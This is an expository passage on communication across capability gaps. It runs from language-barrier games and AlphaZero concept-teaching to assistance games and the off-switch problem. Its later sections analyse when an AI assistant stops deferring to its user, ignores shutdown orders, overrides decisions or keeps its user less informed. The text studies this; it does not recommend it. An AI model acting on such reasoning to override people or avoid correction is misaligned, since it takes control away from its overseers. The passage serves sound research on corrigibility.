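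This policy pair is already optimal, so no other plan would avoid the remaining loss. Blume and Board prove that in common-interest games of this kind, the best equilibrium always has this ambiguity if every possible vocabulary has some chance of occurring. The speaker could make each word clearer by leaving some words unused, but the pair would lose more information than they gained.

### Enough words, but not the same ones

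A speaker can have enough words to express a message and still fail to communicate it. Suppose the adviser wants to tell the patient either to have an operation or to wait, and there are three words, A, B and C. Both know that the adviser knows exactly two of the words, but the patient doesn't know which two. The patient must give each word one of two meanings, so at least two words will have the same meaning. If those are the two the adviser knows, it cannot communicate its recommendation. If the operation is right half the time and each pair of words is equally likely, the patient makes the right choice at most five times in six. Two words would always be enough if the patient knew which two the adviser had.

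The published version of the paper, *Language Barriers* (2013), reports that communication can be severely impaired in this way even when it is common knowledge that both sides have adequate language. *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games* (Blume, 2018) shows that full efficiency can be impossible even when both sides know the speaker has enough messages to convey everything relevant.

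Having more words than meanings can solve the problem. If the adviser always knew three words out of four, and two of the four meant "operate" and two meant "wait", the adviser would always know at least one word for each. Blume gives a general condition, which he calls a rich language. The speaker must have many messages compared with the number of different states of knowledge that the speaker believes the listener thinks the speaker might be in. When this condition holds, there are equilibria in which the speaker's limited vocabulary causes no loss.

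The speaker in these examples lacks words, but a highly capable adviser is more likely to have plenty of words and a patient who understands few of them. *Partial Language Competence* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2019) studies this case and compares it to a tourist in a restaurant in China whose menu has no pictures. The tourist can point to any item, but can't tell which are rice and which are noodles. If three quarters of the dishes served are rice, the tourist expects a 75% chance of rice whatever he points to. Similarly, someone who partly understands a language knows what the unfamiliar words mean on average, but not what each one means.

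One of their examples shows how a speaker who knows the whole language can still fail for this reason. Suppose the patient is equally likely to need an operation or a drug. The right treatment is worth 1 to both parties, the wrong one −3, and waiting 0, so the patient will accept a treatment only if at least 75% sure that it is right. The patient understands one of the adviser's three technical terms, but the adviser doesn't know which.

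If the adviser knew that the patient understood term A, it could use A for the operation and B for the drug. The patient wouldn't understand B but would see that it wasn't A, and so would choose the drug. A patient who understands only C, however, cannot tell A from B, thinks the two treatments equally likely, and waits. Using both B and C for the drug doesn't help, because any mixture that makes patients who understand B sure enough to act leaves those who understand C too unsure. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that no use of the three terms gets every patient the right treatment, even though the adviser could treat each patient correctly if it knew which term that patient understood.

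The two agents could begin by finding out which words they share. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, Blume and Board (2013) acknowledge that one extra round of talk is enough in a very simple case. Larger vocabularies take more rounds, and if talking takes time, establishing a language leaves less time for the decision, so the patient with an hour before the operation would have to choose between the two.

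### Why the damage is limited when interests are shared

Even after the patient learns which words the adviser knows, the adviser may not know that the patient has learned this, the patient may not know whether the adviser knows, and so on. Blume and Board find that these further doubts alone do very little harm to communication if the parties have common interests, even though Aumann's theorem needed full common knowledge.

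They illustrate such doubts with a customer in a hardware shop who may or may not know the term "bow saw". The clerk may remember hearing her use it but be unsure whether she remembers that he heard her. In a numerical example similar to the one about doses, the ideal cutoff for a speaker with two messages is 0.5. The cutoff is 0.549 when the speaker doesn't know whether the listener knows that both messages are available, and 0.510 when the speaker does know this but is unsure whether the listener realises that the speaker knows.

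Their general result is that as the probability that the listener's best guess about the speaker's vocabulary is correct approaches 1, the expected payoff in the best equilibrium approaches what it would be if the vocabulary were common knowledge. This holds whatever doubts remain about who knows what. The result doesn't help the adviser with two words out of three, because the patient's best guess about which words the adviser has is often wrong.

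When interests are not fully aligned, however, the same doubts can make communication fail completely, no matter how many finite levels of knowledge the parties have. So a patient who only suspects that the adviser wants something else may lose much more to an imperfect shared language than one who is sure of the adviser's goals.

All these models keep the parties' vocabularies fixed. In *Correlation through Language Games*, Blume (2025) explicitly assumes that players do not become more articulate or more discerning as they talk. Real patients can learn new words and ideas, so the limits on explanation depend largely on how well a far more capable agent's knowledge can be taught.

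### Teaching chess grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from it that seemed to be missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

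The researchers first searched AlphaZero's network for candidate concepts, which were patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones it had considered. To find out which could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared the remaining candidates with human games and removed the 27.1% that were not new enough.

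Many of the candidates may have been ideas that people already had, or patterns useful in only one position, so the 97.6% does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability.

Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together, the four chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, though one went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

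This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the study had only four players and no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced are less prone to that.

In the lessons, the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, with no verbal explanation or even a label for the concept behind them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn advance weakens the black king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the underlying concept but warn that their description may be incomplete, so an expert may learn to use an idea that nobody can yet state properly.

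That would hardly reassure a patient who knows no medicine. The grandmasters ranked in the top 0.004% of players and could draw on decades of experience to generalise from about a dozen examples. Someone who had just learned the rules would probably have gained very little from the same lesson.

Some evidence also suggests that strong chess programs stop using human concepts partway through their computation. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different program of grandmaster strength. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play. Explaining a move in terms of controlling the centre might therefore describe the position correctly but leave out most of what led the program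 to choose that move.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics should be the best case for explanation, because a proof sets out every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

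One independent checking program accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. No human had read the code through when it appeared, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

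This barrier differs from the one in the language models. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who is not a mathematician, notes that as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, mathematicians already have the vocabulary to understand it, and the obstacle is its length. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge himself expects most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

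Good exposition takes more than cutting, however. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ones. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he also warns against proofs that read too smoothly. When a human author struggles with a step, it usually shows, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers know to slow down there. If an AI removes these signs, the proof becomes easy to read but hard to learn from. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a remedy from the mathematician Martin Hairer that includes having authors rewrite AI-assisted arguments in their own words. Authors who can't rewrite a step this way learn that they don't understand it.

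AI systems can already explain some of their results well. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten research problems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten, at least one of four systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. But mathematicians had already solved these problems, so the solutions were known to be within human reach.

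Mathematicians disagree about how much is missing when a proof is certain to be correct but nobody can understand it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) holds that mathematics matters for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and that formal checking supplies both. De Toffoli and Duede reply in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can grasp and share. A reader who can follow a proof can accept the result without taking anyone's word for it or trusting a checking program.

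### What the patient needs to be shown

The patient's case is closer to the one Hales has in mind, because the patient wants to recover and doesn't need to advance medicine. But a proof would help the patient less than it helps a mathematician. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the Riemann proof without following it because they understood what it was supposed to prove. Experts had already vetted a short formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

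There is no agreed formal statement of "this operation is best for this patient". Such a statement would need a model of the patient's body, a prior over what might go wrong, and a definition of recovery. A computer could check a proof that the recommendation follows from these, but not that the model fits the patient or that the definition matches what the patient wants. If the proof relied on the adviser's prior, a patient with a different prior could accept every step and still decline the operation.

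Explaining why the operation works would not settle these questions either. Even if the adviser described the mechanism perfectly and the patient followed it, the two could mean different things by "recovery". To show that the advice serves their shared goal, the adviser has to connect it to outcomes the patient can recognise. For example, it might show the patient a record of how similar patients fared, which someone who knows no medicine can read.

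A patient doesn't need an explanation from an adviser who knows everything relevant if the two have a common prior and are certain that they share goals. The adviser only has to say "operate" or "wait", however large the capability gap between them.

The adviser needs to explain the operation when the patient knows something relevant that the adviser doesn't. The patient may have reacted badly to an anaesthetic years ago and never thought it worth mentioning. The adviser can ask about anaesthetics, but it can't ask about every fact that might matter. A patient who understands roughly how the operation works can notice which parts of their history bear on it and mention them beforehand.

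## When the more capable agent should defer to the person it serves

The patient's adviser knew that the patient wanted to recover, but a capable agent is often unsure what the person it serves wants. This uncertainty gives it a reason to defer, which means letting the person make the final decision. Some AI researchers hoped this reason would keep very capable machines under human control. However, it weakens as the machine learns more about the person, and can disappear if the machine expects the person to make mistakes.

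### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game in its current form. The human and the robot share a reward at each step, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody gave them those aims.

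In one example, a human can make two office supplies, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. A robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.54 and the robot initially thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.08, but the robot would then conclude that paperclips are worth much more than staples and make 90 more, worth 48.6. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.08 in their own work to gain 1.4 in the robot's, because the robot is so much more productive that the human's work matters mainly as information about $\theta$.

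Early experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the method up to an environment with about $10^{400}$.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to analyze whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

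Acting alone has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[U]$. A human who never makes mistakes allows the action only when $U$ is at least 0, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

and deferring is never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also do harm, even if harm seems very unlikely.

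Neth (2025) recounts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Alice would prevent the bad bookings.

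Alice's refusal has this value only because it depends on what she wants. If Rob thought she pressed the switch at random, he would learn nothing from her decision and have no reason to wait for it.

### How many mistakes the assistant will tolerate

As an illustration, suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the stakes. Correct answers are worth 18 to Rob on average. If all her answers were wrong, Rob would make only the bad bookings, for an average of −8. Asking is therefore worth

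$$18(1-e) - 8e = 18 - 26e,$$

which falls below 10 once $e$ exceeds about 0.31.

Suppose Rob learns more about Alice's tastes and narrows the range to between −10 and 30. Booking without asking is still worth 10, but asking is now worth $11.25 - 12.5e$, so Rob should stop asking once Alice errs more than 10% of the time. The table adds a case that Neth uses and one in which Rob is sure that Alice would benefit.

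| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Book without asking | Ask a faultless Alice | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In general, let $G$ be the average benefit from the good bookings and $L$ the average harm from the bad ones, each counted over all cases, so that $\mathbb{E}[U] = G - L$. If booking looks worthwhile on balance, Rob should ask only when

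$$e < \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Alice's veto can save at most $L$. As Rob becomes more certain that she would like the hotel, $L$ shrinks, and Rob will defer to her only if she makes fewer mistakes. A more capable assistant will usually learn what she wants faster and may also notice more of her mistakes, and both make it more willing to act alone.

Some news increases the benefit of asking Alice. If Rob learns something that lowers the expected value of the booking to 0, then $G$ equals $L$, and Rob should ask anyone whose answers are more accurate than a coin toss. On average, though, learning about Alice's wishes reduces the benefit of asking her.

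Real people may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where the $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the human is. At $\beta = 0$ the human is faultless, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches a coin toss. In the first hotel example with $\beta = 10$, Alice answers wrongly about 14% of the time, but asking is still worth 16.5. It would be worth only 14.4 if she made the same share of mistakes regardless of the stakes.

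A large capability gap may produce the opposite pattern, because the most important decisions can also be the hardest to understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler could neither recognise a fault nor respond to it properly.

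People can also look more error-prone than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who must choose between options they can't rank. The person may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine that assumes everyone has a complete ranking will treat the change as a mistake. If Alice can't say whether a quiet room is better than a good view, Rob may wrongly conclude that her answers are unreliable.

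Designers could try to keep Rob deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. For example, if Rob can't tell which hotel Alice might like, it can't propose a sensible one for her to approve.

### What happens to obedience over time

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses each of a series of orders to learn what a human wants, then either obeys the order or does something else. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human always gives the best order. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

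This disobedience benefits the human if the robot's model is accurate. In the long run, the people who make the most mistakes benefit most, because the robot has more to correct. But their orders are also noisier evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

A confident robot can also be impossible to correct even if the human makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point the human can put the next block on top or at the side. The first shape needs a side block next, while the second needs a top block and a side block, in either order. The human wants the first shape, but the robot assigns that shape a probability of only 25%.

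If the robot assumes that the human builds as if working alone, it expects the human to always place a side block when the goal is the first shape, and to do so half the time when the goal is the second. Seeing a side block raises its estimate for the first shape from 25% to only 40%, so it finishes the wrong shape. A top block would also lead it to the wrong shape, so no move by the human gets the right one built. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

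Lazarski and Fisac show that the problem disappears if the robot expects the human to choose moves partly as signals. Someone who wanted the second shape would have placed a top block to make that clear, so the robot can infer from a side block that the person wants the first. This works no matter how confident the robot was, as long as it gave the right shape some probability. So whether people can correct a capable machine depends partly on whether it treats their actions as attempts to correct it.

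### When the machine's model of the goal is wrong

These results mostly assume that the machine considers what the human really wants as one of the possibilities. Suppose Rob's model covers price and comfort but not Alice's wish to stay near her sister. When she turns down a cheap, comfortable hotel across town, Rob can explain her refusal only as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omitted relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that obeyed every order.

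They proposed a check for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their experiment, and records how often its model can explain a first order. If the model often fails to, the robot keeps obeying.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this check would miss. A programming error might make a robot treat two different actions as the same action. Whenever the human chooses the better one, the robot records a correct prediction, but after the trial it always performs the worse one.

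Carey also built a game in which a robot ignores an order to shut down. An action is worth 2 to the human in half of cases and −50 in the other half. The robot doesn't know which case it is in, and there is a 10% chance that its programmers have reversed a sign. A robot with this error thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54. It still learns from the human's orders, but only which of the two good outcomes to expect. The harmful case and the programming error coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the human is better off not playing.

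The off-switch theorem does not apply here because the faulty robot's beliefs about $U$ exclude the truth. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human has a strategy worth 0.9 on average. Hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid situations in which it would receive such an order. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

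### The problem of fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Suppose Rob could find out exactly what the hotel is worth to Alice by searching her old messages, but searching would reduce the payoff by $c$. Searching and then deciding alone is worth $18 - c$, while asking is worth $18 - 26e$. If Alice errs 10% of the time ($e = 0.1$), Rob should search instead of asking whenever $c$ is less than 2.6, and a more capable assistant can search with a lower $c$.

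Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a general objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty about its goal to make it defer. Such a machine defers because people know something about the goal that it does not. It would do even better to learn this from them and then pursue the goal without them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

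Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the switch, so it rules out blue. The other two possibilities now seem equally likely. Whether it makes only one of them or half of each, it expects to achieve half of the best possible result. It should accept being switched off if it thinks people left to themselves would achieve more than half. With a million possibilities instead of two, people would need to achieve very little for it to accept.

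However, the machine can also resist, find out which of the two it is, and make only that, which it would judge to be close to the best possible result. But people want none of the three. The machine was uncertain only about which wrong goal to pursue, and learning more about people's tastes doesn't fix that.

One reply is that this example depends on a bad prior. If the machine had given people's real goal some probability and learned properly, it would have learned that goal from the evidence. If it then refused to be switched off, it would be right that switching it off would make people worse off. Astral Codex Ten reports that Russell gave much the same reply. He added that even if the prior excluded the exact goal, a machine with almost the same goal might give people 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

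Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made the objection, answered that a machine stops learning when further evidence no longer seems worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule that people now know how to write down to stop far from what they really want. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two mainly disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

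The reply about priors is sound, but it removes much of the off-switch game's appeal. People want to be able to switch a machine off because they doubt they will get its learning rule right the first time. Uncertainty makes the machine defer only while it still has something to learn under that rule, whether or not the rule is good. If learning is slow, this deference may still be useful because it gives researchers time to improve the rule. But it doesn't protect against a rule that makes the machine confident in the wrong answer.

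More data may not help either, because the same behaviour can fit different goals. Suppose Alice approves 70% of the hotels Rob proposes. She may be right every time, with 30% of the hotels bad for her, or every hotel may be good for her and she wrongly rejects 30% of them. Rob should respect her refusals in the first case and ignore them in the second, but her approval rate is the same in both. To tell them apart, he needs other evidence, such as how she felt about the hotels afterwards, or an assumption about how people make mistakes.

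### If the goals really are shared

Suppose Rob has learned exactly what Alice wants, knows everything relevant that she knows, and is right that she is about to refuse a hotel she would love. If he books it anyway, she gets an outcome they both rank higher, so his decision to stop deferring isn't a failure when judged only by their shared goal. He has still overridden her, because the decision was hers to make, and she may have moral reasons to object even if she enjoys her stay.

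Alice cannot tell from the booking whether Rob's belief is correct, because an assistant that had confidently learned the wrong goal would also book the hotel and give the same explanation. A machine that shares her goals can therefore look just like one that Carey's programmers got wrong.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. The agent must know the human's values and everything the human has observed, and must have control over whether it shuts down. The human must also never request a shutdown that isn't needed. An agent that meets these conditions learns nothing new from the request.

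A request to stop is evidence even when it comes from someone who knows less than the agent. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent that would otherwise keep running should change its mind when a person urgently asks it to stop, because the request makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose an assistant thinks its plan has a 1% chance of disaster, and a disaster would do ten times as much harm as the plan would otherwise do good. It should stop if the chance of disaster exceeds about 9%. If people object to 90% of disastrous plans and 5% of safe ones, an objection raises that chance to 15%, and the assistant stops. If they instead object to 20% of safe plans, an objection raises it to only about 4%, and the assistant continues.

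Thorstad's argument is strongest when people rarely raise false alarms. As the capability gap widens, an assistant may make more plans that are safe but look alarming to people who can't follow them. If people object to many of these plans, each objection is weaker evidence of danger, even when the plan would be disastrous.

### Why deference is not guaranteed

Neth accepts the set-up of the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences and is uncertain what they are. But Neth drops three of the assumptions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make about the machine:

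- It maximises expected utility.
- It is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence.
- It has perfect access to the person's actual preferences when the person responds.

The first two matter because the argument for deference resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, since they may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead them. It can also fail for an agent that thinks it might process evidence wrongly, as any real machine might reasonably think, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable.

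Dropping the third assumption causes trouble even if the machine is an ideal Bayesian, because Alice might misspeak, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. In the example where Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, a 2% chance of a misleading answer is enough to make Rob book without asking. Rob could instead hear her answer before deciding, but would book whatever she said. Booking is still worthwhile after a refusal because, although there is only about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, it is worth an average of 45 to her if she would and −5 if she wouldn't.

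Deferring to Alice is therefore different from listening to her, because deferring means Rob gives up the option of ignoring what she says. The same calculation works for any error rate above 0, if Rob is confident enough to begin with.

Neth's most serious criticism is that the off-switch game may not spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. It was supposed to, because a machine uncertain about those preferences would ask the human. But once the human's answers can mislead, the machine's prior over human preferences determines whether it asks, and a correct prior may be as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. The machine might still defer in most cases, but Neth points out that one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic.

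### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Designers could instead make deference a separate aim. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an assistant one reward for complying with commands and another for helping. It proves that being open to correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so an agent can do either without the other. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the assistant's other tasks, so that no gain on those tasks could justify ignoring it.

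An assistant built this way no longer strictly shares Alice's goals, unless she also cares that much about having the final say. It will sometimes obey an instruction that goes against her interests by her own standards. If she errs 5% of the time in the last example, always deferring is worth 38.45 and booking without asking is worth 40, so always deferring leaves her 1.55 worse off on average.

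That calculation uses Rob's beliefs, which the designers may doubt. Suppose they think Rob's model might have left something out, and that booking the hotel without asking would then lose Alice 50. Deferring would lose her only 2.5 on average, because she mistakenly approves just 5% of the time. If the designers think the chance of such a fault is above about 3%, they should make Rob always defer, even though Rob would consider this a mistake based on its own model.

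## What changes when each side knows things the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and also knows what she wants. This is usually not true with a far more capable assistant, because it has read code or seen scans that its user hasn't. If it asks her permission, she may refuse a good plan because she lacks a fact that it has. So even if she never makes a mistake and the two want exactly the same thing, the assistant may sometimes do better by acting without asking.

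### Deleting files without asking

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a game in which a human and an assistant each see only part of the situation but receive the same payoff. After seeing its part, the assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works properly on only one version. It can tell whether this is legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, but the user can't. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unrun is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

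| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always waits. If the user has version 1.0, running the code is worth 3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, the average is 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

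This plan loses the payoff of 3 that legacy code would have earned on version 1.0, because the user can't tell that case from the one where her computer crashes. The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal policy pair.

| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
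|---|---|
| The assistant never asks | 0.5 |
| The assistant always waits | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code and waits with modern code | 1.75 |
| The two share everything they know | 2 |

A user who understood all this would agree to the third arrangement in advance, and the assistant would then be using authority she had given it. Without that agreement, the assistant overrides her whenever it runs legacy code. On version 1.0 she would have refused if asked, and she is better off because the assistant didn't ask. The code fails on version 2.0, and she sees only that the assistant ran bad code without permission.

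### When one side's information adds nothing

The size of the gap in information does not settle who should decide. It matters more whether the less informed party knows anything that the other doesn't. Let $S$ be the true situation, and let $O_H$ and $O_A$ be what the human and the assistant observe. The human's observations are redundant if

$$P(S \mid O_A, O_H) = P(S \mid O_A),$$

so that someone who knew what the assistant saw would learn nothing more about the situation from what the human saw. Garber and colleagues prove that there is then an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never waits. If the assistant's observations are the redundant ones, there is an optimal pair in which it always waits.

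To see why, suppose the human's observations are redundant. The assistant can work out how likely she is to have made each possible observation, pick one at random with those probabilities, and do what she would have done after making it. On average, this is exactly as good as asking her. The assistant can also choose the best action directly, which is at least as good as picking at random in this way.

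This result holds even if neither party knows the whole truth. Suppose two doctors have read the same blurred scan and one has also seen a blood test. The doctor who has seen the blood test can decide as well alone as the two could together, even if the diagnosis remains uncertain. The original off-switch game is another special case, because the robot's observations add nothing to what the human already knows.

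The situation $S$ includes what the human wants, so her observations are redundant only if the assistant has already learned everything relevant about both her wishes and the world. For example, a patient's unrecorded reaction to an anaesthetic is not redundant.

Two people can also do worse when information is divided between them. Suppose a treatment is worth 2 if two test results differ and −1 if they match, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the adviser sees one result and the patient sees the other, they can average at most 0.75 without talking. If the patient learns only whether the results differ, and the adviser learns nothing, they can average 1.

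### Why informing the human can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant does not always defer more as its user learns more. They use a variant of the file example with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running either type of code has a negative average payoff, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The assistant does best by waiting whichever type of code it has, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

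Now suppose she can see the full version number. On version 1.1 she should approve code B and refuse code A, but she can't tell which code she has. If the assistant still waited every time, she would approve on version 1.1 because the average payoff is 0.5, and the overall expected payoff would rise to 7/6.

The pair can do better, because her decisions are now bad whenever the assistant has code A. She would stop code A on version 1.0, where it is worth 1, and allow it on version 1.1, where it is worth −2. The best policy is therefore for the assistant to run code A immediately and wait for her decision only with code B. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3, so the extra information helped.

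Taking information away from the assistant can backfire too. In another of their examples, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a program, at the risk of adding new ones. Only the programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert. The attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4 for a novice, depending on whether the program has few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 for an expert.

An assistant that can distinguish all three bug levels waits unless there are many bugs, and the pair gets the best possible payoff, 11/6. If it can distinguish only "few" from "more than a few", it waits only when there are few, and the payoff falls to 10/6. A designer who limited what the assistant could see to make it more deferential would instead halve how often it waits.

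### Waiting as a message

Waiting also gives the user information. In the first file example, a user who knows the assistant's rule can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues suggest that this partly explains their results, because waiting can convey one bit of information, and the most useful bit to send may change when the user learns something new.

In that example, though, the user would make the same choices even if she drew no conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues repeated their analysis with a human who ignores this clue, and found that giving her better information could still make the assistant defer less and could also lower the payoff. In one case, a user who can't distinguish two situations approves in both, and the assistant switches itself off when it knows the action would do harm. Once she can tell the situations apart, she refuses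 in one of them, even though the assistant would have chosen well there, and the expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

An assistant with such a user would have a reason to keep her less informed, even though it wants what she wants.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where the outcome depends on whether the human understands the message. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab for an item on a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the grab's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve it.

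Asking her costs 100. If she treats the question as a routine request, she will say yes, so the robot gains nothing by asking. It therefore makes the grab without asking, and the stack probably falls.

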